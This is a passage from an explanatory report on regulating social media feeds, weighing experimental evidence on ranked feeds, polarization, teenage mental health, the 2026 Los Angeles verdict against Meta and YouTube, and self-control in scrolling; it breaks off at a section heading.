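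The comparison with three years of polarization somewhat overstates the effect. The researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, and a mood that follows a week of calmer posts may not last as long as a trend that built up over decades. The margins of error are also wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. The two effects were about equal, which is a little odd because the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group and raised it by only 23% in the other. All the participants were party supporters who used X on a computer in an election season and already saw a fair amount of politics. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the content of a ranked feed can affect hostility, at least briefly.

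*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether such effects last. The study used a browser extension to change the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One alternative ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher and insults and outrage lower. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

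Together, the five alternative feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as the long-term trend widens it in two and a half years. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Only the feed that moved insults down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) had significant effects individually.

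The researchers tested ten outcomes, so one result that barely passes the usual 5% threshold could be luck, though it is reassuring that all five estimates were in the same direction. The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the extension added news or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes. Time spent on the platforms barely changed. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a platform could adopt calmer ranking without losing much business.

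The evidence doesn't quite show that better ranking beats no ranking, even though these re-ranking experiments reduced affective polarization and the experiments with chronological feeds found no reduction. Neither Piccardi and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues included a group with a chronological feed. The 0.027 reduction is also slightly smaller than the smallest effect the Meta study was designed to detect, so a chronological feed could have reduced polarization almost as much in 2020 without the study detecting it.

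The experiments show that ranking needn't make people more hostile, and that a platform could make its feed slightly less divisive. But someone would have to decide which posts are divisive, a judgment that a chronological feed doesn't require. A post that says one party is a danger to democracy might be partisan abuse or a fair warning, and the software has to treat it as one or the other.

Users could design their own feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used software to interview people about what they wanted and then build each of them a custom feed from posts on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply feeds. Of the participants who were interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed, and 29% preferred one built from their own unaided description. The study measured which feed people liked but not the political effects of using it.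 Given what Milli and colleagues found about stated preferences, people might well use such a tool to filter out the other side.

### When everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. A law would change everyone's feed, and the effects could be very different.

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few users gives the people who write posts little reason to write differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a politician has a million followers. Under ranking, her angry posts reach 200,000 of them and her measured posts reach 50,000, while in a chronological feed either kind would reach 80,000. If researchers give 1% of her followers a chronological feed, her angry posts still reach about 199,000 people and her measured ones about 50,000. She keeps writing angry posts, and the followers in the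 experiment see them too. If a law gives all her followers a chronological feed, both kinds of post reach 80,000, and anger gains her no extra reach unless her followers repost it more.

A trial that randomizes individual users would miss this effect even if it were enormous, because both groups read the same politician. The Meta study had a similar problem. As Iyer notes, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so some of what ranking had promoted reached them through those friends.

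A trial can also make chronological feeds look worse than they would be under a law. *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), a blog post by a former employee of a social media company, describes an internal report that supposedly proved the value of ranking. When the company switched off ranking for a small group of users for a few weeks, they scrolled past more posts and spent less time in the app. But ranking had allowed accounts to post as much as they liked, because the software would pick out the best posts and hide the rest. Without ranking, the users in the trial saw many posts that nobody would have written if every feed were chronological.

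The argument about flooding in the previous section implies the opposite effect. Both effects could occur, and nobody knows what the net effect would be or how long it would take to emerge. Stray and colleagues expect their calmer rankings to work better across a whole platform, partly because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and partly because writers would adapt. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

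Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to get round the problem with a simulation. They used records of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, covering politicians and news outlets, whom they call leaders, and the users who reposted them. After they removed irregular users, each month's data covered about 75 to 90 leaders and 7,400 to 9,400 users. For each user and leader, the model calculates:

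expected reposts = posts the user sees × share of them from that leader × chance of reposting that leader

In the ranked feed, each leader's share of what a user sees depends on how often that leader posts and on what similar users reposted the month before. In the simulated chronological feed, users see only leaders they themselves reposted the month before, and those who post more appear more often. The other two quantities stay the same. The researchers could switch any fraction of users to the chronological feed, from 10% to all of them.

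With everyone switched, the average user made 1.5 fewer reposts a month but spread them more evenly, across the equivalent of about one more leader. The leaders' audiences also became less segregated. Modularity, a score that is high when audiences form separate clusters with little overlap, fell in every run of the simulation, by 0.11 on average. With only 10% of users switched, it fell in 86% of runs.

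A survey of individuals can't detect this kind of change, because it is a property of the whole network. But the simulation leaves out most of what makes a platform-wide change hard to predict. Leaders write the same posts whatever the feed, so an angry politician never adopts a calmer tone in response to it, and users never discover new leaders. The model also omits users' attitudes, so it can't show whether people with less segregated feeds become less hostile.

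A less segregated feed also doesn't necessarily show people more from their political opponents. In the Meta study, the chronological feed lowered like-minded sources' share of what people saw on Facebook from 53.7% to 48.1%, but it also lowered the other side's share from 20.7% to 18.7%. Moderate and politically mixed sources made up the difference.

Researchers could run better experiments by switching whole groups of friends or whole towns off ranked feeds, which would capture how users influence each other. But the incentives of a politician or newspaper with a national audience wouldn't change unless most of the country switched. A national law would therefore be the first proper test, provided researchers started measuring well before it took effect.

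## Do these feeds damage mental health?

People often mix up three claims: that social media as a whole makes people unhappy, that it harms the young in particular, and that ranked feeds or infinite scroll cause the harm. The case for a law about feeds depends on the last claim, which has by far the least evidence. Instagram users also exchange private messages, see classmates' holiday photographs and are sometimes bullied, so Instagram could harm them even if the feed is not the cause.

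### Paying people to stay away

Paying randomly chosen users to stop using social media is a good way to test whether it affects their mood. In the best-known early trial, published in 2020, four economists randomly chose some of about 2,900 American Facebook users and paid them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

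Two of the economists later repeated the idea on a much larger scale, in the same project with Meta that tested chronological feeds in 2020. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. About a quarter could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks, and the rest got $25 for one week. Because everybody quit for a while and felt part of the same study, people were less likely to report feeling better just because they thought they should.

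Afterwards the researchers asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. On an index of the three answers, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is no longer significant after a correction for the 61 outcomes the project tested.

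These effects are small. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, and Republicans in the sample scored 0.48 higher than otherwise similar Democrats. The effects may be larger for some people, though. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111, while no other group in the Instagram trial improved significantly. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result could be a fluke, but critics of Instagram had long worried most about young women.

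Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones and found that about three quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, web browsing and other app use, rather than with time offline. If every ranked feed were equally bad for people, a trial like this might find almost no effect. It is therefore quite good evidence of what might happen if a law drove people from one app to another, but poor evidence of what life without feeds would be like.

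Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a review of 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, and raised well-being by 0.36. Most of the experiments lasted one to three weeks. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), which pooled 32 trials, estimated the benefit at 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

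Other reviews found no clear benefit. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) reviewed experiments in which people gave up social media completely. According to PsyPost, it found no significant change in positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction, whether the break lasted a day or nearly a month. A 2024 review by the psychologist Chris Ferguson found an average benefit with an effect size of 0.088 and a margin of error that included zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. They argued that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, perhaps because they missed their apps, while longer breaks made them feel better, and that the average hid this difference.

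The small trials probably overstate the benefit. Participants usually know whether they are in the group that cut down, most have heard that social media is bad for them, and journals are less likely to publish a small study that finds no effect. The large trial may understate the benefit, since it removed only one app at a time and its participants were older. A break probably makes the average adult a little happier, by between 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations.

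### The argument about teenagers

Hardly any of these experiments included children. Lind, Schueller and Odgers examined 40 of them in *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth* and found no participant younger than 16, according to ScienceBlog. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, one expert objected that the paper isn't a systematic review and another pointed out that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee, but neither objection changes the participants' ages. The 2025 review pooled 32 trials, whose participants were all students or adults, with an average age of 23.

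The case that social media harms teenagers therefore draws on many other kinds of evidence. Its best-known advocate is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* helped inspire bans on children's accounts. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask whether social media is reasonably safe for teenagers today and, separately, whether its spread in the early 2010s caused the later rise in teenage depression and anxiety in many Western countries. They think the evidence that it is unsafe today is much stronger than the evidence that it caused the historical rise, though they also believe it contributed substantially to that rise.

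Haidt and Rausch cite a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 25% of American teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep. In the same survey, 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch also cite a correlational study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who spent five hours or more a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Other studies they cite looked at the spread of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, and all found that mental health got worse afterwards, especially among young people. But fast internet also brought games, streaming and pornography, so social media may not be the only cause.

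Odgers (2024), a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring*. She wrote that the book's claim of an epidemic caused by technology is "not supported by science" and could distract people from the real causes. She thinks studies that follow young people over time suggest that teenagers who are already unhappy use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show this, and that most of the best recent studies find that heavy use comes before depression.

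One such study, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed 1,195 pupils in Melbourne from the age of 12. Among pupils who used social media for more than two hours a day, there were 6.3 more cases of serious depressive symptoms per 100 a year later than among those who used it for less than one hour. The estimated risks were highest at ages 12 and 13. Because social media use was measured first, depression is less likely to explain it, but a third factor, such as trouble at home, could still lead to both. Allcott and colleagues compared this kind of evidence with an experiment on the same people and found that the standard non-experimental methods gave estimates that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

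Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, objects mainly to how people use the evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three prominent reports on teenagers and social media. The reports relied on broadly similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources and reached different conclusions. Mansfield et al. (2025), which Przybylski co-wrote, warns against attributing changes in young people's mental health to technology alone.

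International surveys give some support to that warning. The World Happiness Report (2026), which includes the chapters by Haidt and Przybylski, finds that young people's well-being has fallen only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although teenagers elsewhere use social media about as much. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, Western European girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost one point lower, out of ten, than girls who used it for less than one hour. For boys outside Western Europe, the difference was close to zero. Across all the countries, a strong sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction about six times as large as the gain associated with light social media use.

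Legislators need to know whether changing the product would help teenagers now, and they don't have to settle what happened in 2012 to judge that. The more harm a mistaken change would do, the surer they need to be. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge as a civil jury would, on whether harm is more likely than not, because they think a mistaken restriction would do children little harm. That is debatable for a ban on accounts, which would take away something many teenagers value, but more convincing for a rule that makes them press a button to see more posts.

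### A doubled risk and a tiny correlation

The two camps often seem to contradict each other when they are describing the same data. In a famous 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, the use of digital technology explained just 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes, as Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* recalls. This sounds incompatible with a doubled risk of depression, but it isn't. Take an invented group of 1,000 teenagers in which heavy users are twice as likely as the rest to be depressed:

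| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users | 20 | 80 |
| 900 other teenagers | 90 | 810 |

The correlation between heavy use and depression in this group is about 0.10, and heavy use explains about 0.9% of the variation in depression (the square of the correlation). The percentage is small because most teenagers, including most depressed teenagers, aren't heavy users. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* criticizes research that reports only correlations, because correlations can hide a risk concentrated in heavy users.

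Even if heavy use caused the entire difference in this example, a law that ended heavy use would prevent 10 of the 110 cases. A parent of a heavy user should care about the doubled risk, but a health minister might reasonably look first for the causes of the other 100 cases.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. A 2022 review of 226 studies found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Haidt and Rausch argue that the broad measure understates the harm. They have a point, but a measure that includes friendship and a sense of purpose may also capture benefits that a depression questionnaire misses.

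Averages in experiments can also hide a vulnerable minority. If a break from an app improved the mood of one person in ten by 0.5 standard deviations and did nothing for the others, the average benefit would be 0.05, roughly what the big Facebook and Instagram trials found. The average would be the same if a fifth of people gained 0.5 and a tenth lost 0.5. In the 47-country survey, boys who used social media for more than seven hours a day were more likely than light users to rate their lives a perfect ten, but also more likely to rate them four or less. However, Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between heavier and lighter users, or between people who started out less happy and those who started out happier. The evidence for a badly affected minority is therefore weaker among adults than the correlations among teenagers might suggest.

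A small change in average well-being can still affect many people. Haidt and Rausch calculate that if two weeks of reduced use raised everyone's well-being by 0.22 standard deviations, the number of young adults below a common cut-off for probable depression would fall by about a third. Their arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 0.22. With the Facebook trial's estimate of 0.060, the number would fall by about a tenth. Both calculations assume that everyone's well-being improves by the same amount and that the improvement lasts.

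### When everyone's friends are online

Like the political experiments, trials in which one person quits may miss much of the harm. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, imagines a girl named Alice who began using social media young and got into the habit of comparing herself with other people. Three weeks offline may do little to break that habit, though three years might do more, so a short trial of quitting could find a small effect even if joining had done her a lot of harm. Alice's classmates also stay online while she is away. They repeat what they saw there, their moods affect hers, and they may leave her out of plans they make in the app.

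Some evidence supports this kind of spillover. A chapter of the World Happiness Report on 30 European countries estimates that internet use is good for people when few of their peers are on social media and becomes harmful as more of them join. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* describes a planned trial that will randomize groups of young friends instead of individuals.

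Felton concludes that small effects in existing trials are little evidence against Haidt's theory, but he does not endorse it. By the same reasoning, the trials can't do much to confirm the theory. A law would apply to all of a teenager's friends for years, so it could help teenagers more than the trials suggest. However, a law that only changed the feed would leave them all on the same app.

### Is the feed responsible?

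Some of the worst harms that Haidt and Rausch describe can happen without a feed. In 2022 Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Strangers reach children mainly through messages and friend suggestions, and a ban on ranked feeds would leave both in place unless the law covered them too.

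Facebook's early history also suggests that social media can do harm without a feed. When Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, students' mental health got worse as it arrived. Allcott and colleagues, who cite this finding, note that Facebook had no news feed at the time. Something else about the site seems to have harmed students, though today's feeds could do additional damage.

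#### What TikTok recommends

The most alarming evidence about recommender systems comes from audits, in which researchers open test accounts and record what the app shows them. In 2023 Amnesty International and its partners ran TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. Some of these accounts lingered on videos about mental health. After five or six hours, almost half the videos TikTok showed them were potentially harmful videos about mental health, about ten times as many as it showed accounts without that interest. Amnesty tested three more accounts in France in 2025. Within 20 minutes their feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and within 45 minutes two of the accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

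*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit, compared accounts whose first searches sought help with accounts whose first searches expressed distress. The type of search made little difference to how safe the feed was. Accounts that engaged with mental health videos soon had feeds full of them, and those seeking help got more supportive videos but also material about suicide and self-harm. Accounts that avoided the subject saw much less of it within the week, but it never disappeared completely.

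Audits are good evidence that the recommender system causes the exposure, because accounts that behave differently on the same app get very different feeds. They don't measure how the videos affect viewers, because the test accounts aren't real people. They also don't show how many real teenagers behave like the test accounts, which are designed to linger on one subject for hours. A distressed 14-year-old, the kind of user people worry about most, might well do that.

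*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 21 adults who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants struggled to see how their own actions changed their feeds, or why a feed left them feeling worse, and they wanted more direct control. The paper also reviews evidence that recommended videos help people find information, support and others with the same illness. The workshops help explain how a feed might hurt someone, but 21 participants are too few to estimate how often that happens.

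#### Sleep

Lost sleep is the most plausible way that infinite scroll could harm mental health, because an endless feed gives a tired person no obvious point to stop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a typical user of one of China's largest short-video apps scrolls through about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours in the app. Someone who does this at midnight loses sleep, and lack of sleep is closely associated with depression.

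Researchers agree more about sleep than about almost anything else in this debate. Arslan (2025), in *Consensus*, criticizes an attempt to find claims that experts on both sides could accept. The only causal claim they agreed on was that heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause sleep problems. In a study of 373 young adults, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, found that symptoms of insomnia fell by 14.5% and symptoms of depression by 24.8% after a week of reduced use. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway.

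The British government has piloted limits on teenagers' social media use. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes pilots in which some 13- to 17-year-olds were limited to 15 minutes a day, others had a night-time curfew, and others removed the apps. Families found the curfew easiest to keep, and it produced the most consistent reports of better sleep, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. The pilots relied on interviews and families' own accounts, so they can't measure the size of the effect.

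None of these studies separates the effects of endless scrolling from those of other phone use. A curfew also stops messages from friends, and a teenager whose feed ended at eleven could still switch to a game. If lost sleep causes most of the harm, a limit on night-time use would address it more directly than a ban on ranking.

#### Experiments on the feed itself

Very few experiments have changed the feed and then measured people's mental health. The largest, a re-ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues, found no effect on well-being. However, it replaced one ranked feed with another, and participants' phones kept showing the usual feeds. The 2023 experiment on X, which included a chronological feed, found no effect on life satisfaction either. Both studies involved adults, and neither removed infinite scroll.

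Surveys from Latin America also hint that ranked feeds make people less happy. The World Happiness Report finds that using platforms built around contact with other people is associated with greater happiness there, while heavy use of platforms built around ranked content tends to be associated with less. This doesn't show that ranking is the cause, because unhappy or lonely people may prefer videos to conversation.

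The evidence that these feeds damage mental health is a thin basis for a law. More than 35,000 people took part in the two largest deactivation trials, and thousands more in smaller ones, but no published experiment appears to have measured teenagers' mental health after removing infinite scroll or giving them a chronological feed. The best case for blaming the feed is that recommender systems show distressing material to people who dwell on it, heavy use probably reduces sleep, and design features probably make use heavier. Each step is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much harm results.

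### The Los Angeles verdict

The jury that found against Meta and Google in March 2026 considered a narrower question, whether the platforms had harmed one person. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded $6 million. In June the companies asked the judge to order a new trial or set the verdict aside (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026)). The judge refused (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed (KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

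The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Other juries have also found against Meta. When Smithsonian magazine (2026) covered the lawsuits, the company had already been ordered to pay almost $1 billion that year.

Internal documents have become central to this wave of litigation. Haidt and Rausch quote many that whistleblowers leaked or companies had to hand over in court. In one chat, a Meta researcher told a colleague that "IG is a drug", and their exchange compared staff to drug pushers. A TikTok executive said that compulsive use was "baked into" the product. Facebook estimated that 12.5% of its users had compulsive habits that affected their sleep, work or relationships.

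Most of these documents are better evidence of what employees believed than of what the apps do. A worried employee may have seen alarming data, or may only have read public news coverage. But what a company knew is very relevant to whether it was negligent, since a company that suspects danger has more reason to investigate and warn people.

One document describes an experiment called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked randomly selected users in 2020 to leave Facebook for a week. Those who left reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta stopped the work, arguing that press coverage of the company had tainted the results. People who have read that Facebook makes them miserable may indeed expect to feel better without it, but the same objection would apply to many of the other trials. The much larger study that Meta joined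 later that year also found a benefit, though a small one.

A civil jury in California decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. The verdict therefore means jurors thought the design of these apps probably contributed substantially to one woman's illness. It doesn't show how many other users have suffered the same harm or, because it covered a whole set of design features, how much infinite scroll contributed by itself.

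A jury can reach such a finding even when the effect on the average user is small. If heavy use doubles the risk of depression, half of the depressed heavy users would have been well without it. The general formula is:

share of cases caused = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Among girls in the British study, the heaviest users had 2.65 times the light users' risk of depression. If heavy use caused all of that difference, there would be a 62% chance that it caused the depression of a randomly chosen depressed girl in the heaviest-use group, which would meet the "more likely than not" standard. Researchers still disagree about whether it did, and jurors had to judge the question from competing experts' testimony and the details of one person's life. The appeal probably won't resolve the disagreement, since appeal courts mainly review whether the trial judge applied the law correctly.

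## Do people scroll by choice?

There are two ways to explain why a woman spends two hours on TikTok before bed. Economists usually begin with revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. On this view, she preferred TikTok to reading or sleeping, and a ban on endless feeds would take away something she wants. The other explanation is failed self-control. She meant to stop after twenty minutes, and the next morning she wishes she had. A ban might then protect her from the effects of her own scrolling. Both explanations fit the same two hours, so screen-time figures can't show which is right.

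People's own accounts suggest that they often don't scroll by choice. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people who tried to resist television or social media failed 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking or alcohol. These rates don't show that Instagram is more than twice as tempting as cigarettes, because giving in to a video has minor consequences and people may not try very hard to resist. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of sessions that users regretted, describes people who opened an app for one purpose and drifted into recommended videos. One of them, who had wanted to look something up, said, "I'm not here for this, but I ended up getting caught in it."

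Saying you want to scroll less is weak evidence that you do, though, because people often say they ought to do things, such as read more novels, without acting on it. A better test is whether people will give something up in order to scroll less.

### Paying people to cut down, and letting them limit themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran such a test with about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers wanted to separate two possible causes of high use. One is habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more next week. This isn't necessarily harmful, since people also form habits like running. The other is a self-control problem, in which people use an app more than they would have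 chosen in advance.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They had partly lost the habit by the time the payments stopped, since they still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the other participants over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

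The payments can't reveal a self-control problem, because someone who enjoys all their time on Instagram might still use it less if paid to. So the researchers also let 60% of participants, chosen in a separate random draw, set a daily time limit on each app, without paying them to do so. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and four in five of these participants couldn't override a limit immediately. Someone who always sticks to their plans would have no use for these limits, which could only stop them from doing what they want.

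When participants could limit their own use, 78% set limits tight enough to make a difference and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. About 4% switched the limits off for good, and 94% of the people who reached the start of the treatments finished the study.

#### From 24 minutes to 31%

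The paper's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. It combines the two results:

1. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. The researchers assume that the limits removed the self-control problem completely, so they take this as its immediate effect.
2. The payments show how far habits carry over. A cut of 56 minutes in one three-week period led to a cut of 19 minutes in the next, or about 0.34 minutes for each minute. The direct effect on later periods fades quickly, to 0.10 and then 0.03, and the total comes to about 0.49.
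3. Without self-control problems, use would therefore keep falling for a while. The first 24.3 minutes would weaken the habit and take away another 12, those 12 would take away about 6, and so on.
4. The series adds up to 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day. Participants began at 153 minutes a day, and 48 is 31% of that.

The experiment measured only about half of those 48 minutes, equal to 16% of use, and the rest is an estimate from the model. If habits weaken as the model predicts, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, which counts against the model. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits. But if people set their limits too generously to remove the whole problem, the true share is higher, and most of the paper's 19 alternative calculations give a larger figure. The experiment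 therefore directly supports the 16% figure, and 31% is a reasonable guess about the long run.

Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. A ban would apply equally to all of them, including the roughly 42% who had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

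Someone who believes in revealed preference can point out that only 5% of the sample had been using an app to limit their phone use before the study, which is surprisingly few if a third of their use was unwanted. People may not know about such tools, or may find the usual ones too easy to override. But the lost time may also not matter much to them. Their responses to the payments suggest that 39% of their use was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them.

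People spent about half the time they saved with the limits, or 12 minutes a day, on other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set a limit. The payments caused no detectable shift of this kind. A ban on a feature resembles the limits more than the payments, because it blocks one thing without rewarding anyone for putting the phone down.

The experiment restricted time on the apps but didn't change how they worked, so it can't show how much of the unwanted use comes from infinite scroll or ranking. The six apps included web browsers but not TikTok. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, and the experiment took place in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos took over so many feeds. Those videos may have made the problem worse.

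### Is it addiction?

The three economists call the combination of habit and self-control problems "digital addiction". Their definition is precise, but broad enough to count a man as mildly addicted if he scrolls for ten minutes longer than he planned each night and finds it slightly harder to skip the next night, though no doctor would treat him for it. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no entry for social media. Critics such as ITIF emphasize this omission.

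Questionnaires don't show whether people scroll by choice either. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one symptom from the more severe end of an addiction scale, such as trying and failing to cut down. For the milder symptoms, the figure was 84%. But the survey also asked about checking the phone on waking, which more than 70% did. That may not be a sign of addiction, since many people use their phone as an alarm clock.

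*A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, concludes that researchers have found it easier to show how design holds attention than to justify the word "addiction". The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) gives a reason to distinguish heavy use from addiction. In the authority's earlier survey of young people, time on social media had no apparent relation to general well-being, but respondents with more signs of addiction had lower well-being. Some of that link may come from how addiction is measured, because addiction scales ask people whether their use causes them problems.

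Legislators could avoid the word "addictive" and use a test from a brief by Allcott and colleagues. The researchers call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to set aside more time for the app. Both kinds increase use, so a company can't use its data on viewing time to tell them apart. To test infinite scroll, someone could ask users on Sunday whether they want it on for the coming week.

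### What free apps are worth to people

People can use something too much and still get a lot out of it. The economists estimated, in dollars, how much users lost through overuse in their experiment. A charge of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a charge of about $1.09 would have cut it by 24.3 minutes, the same as the limits did. The loss on those minutes ranged from almost nothing to $1.09 an hour, so it averaged half of that, or 22 cents a day over 24.3 minutes.

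That is about $80 a year per person, or $20.3 billion across 254 million American users. For comparison, the brief cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Across the same number of users, that is roughly $200 to $1,200 each. By this measure, people with self-control problems still gain from social media on balance.

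These figures are a serious argument against closing the apps but a much weaker one against changing a feature, because they measure the value of the whole app. A man might need to be paid $500 to give up Instagram for a year, mostly because of his friends' messages, and not care whether the feed has an end. Such estimates also usually assume that everyone else's behaviour stays the same, which can make an app look better for people than it is.

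### Staying because everyone else does

Suppose a student, Maya, would want $50 to leave Instagram for a month while her friends stay. The usual measure of the app's value counts this as a $50 benefit to her. But she would also pay $20 for everyone, including herself, to leave. Compared with a world without Instagram, she is $20 worse off using it and would be $70 worse off if she alone left, so she keeps using it.

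*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had real incentives to answer honestly. Both apps made students better off by the usual measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the costs that an app imposes on people who don't use it, such as social exclusion. Large shares of each platform's active users would have preferred that it not exist.

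Maya has no self-control problem, so a time limit on her phone wouldn't help her. She scrolls by choice, but she can't get the outcome she likes best on her own, because it depends on what everyone else does. This problem is a better argument for a general rule than poor self-control is, since people with poor self-control can at least try to limit their own use. The two problems can also make each other worse. If one student's overuse makes the app harder for her friends to leave, they use it more too and form habits of their own.

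People can sometimes coordinate without a law. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade and school have signed. According to the brief, more than 145,000 families have joined since 2017. TikTok's users, however, cannot find each other the way the small group of parents in one grade can.

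The findings are about whole platforms, so their implications for feeds aren't obvious. Some students who would like TikTok to disappear might also want a version with page breaks to disappear. A feed that ends might make it easier to leave, because a student who logs off would miss less. But a feed limited to friends' posts could make it harder. If Instagram shows mostly videos by strangers, someone who leaves can find similar videos elsewhere, but she can't replace her classmates' posts. Researchers could test this by asking students what they would pay to change everyone's feed, rather than to shut down the app for everyone.

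### What happens when researchers change the design

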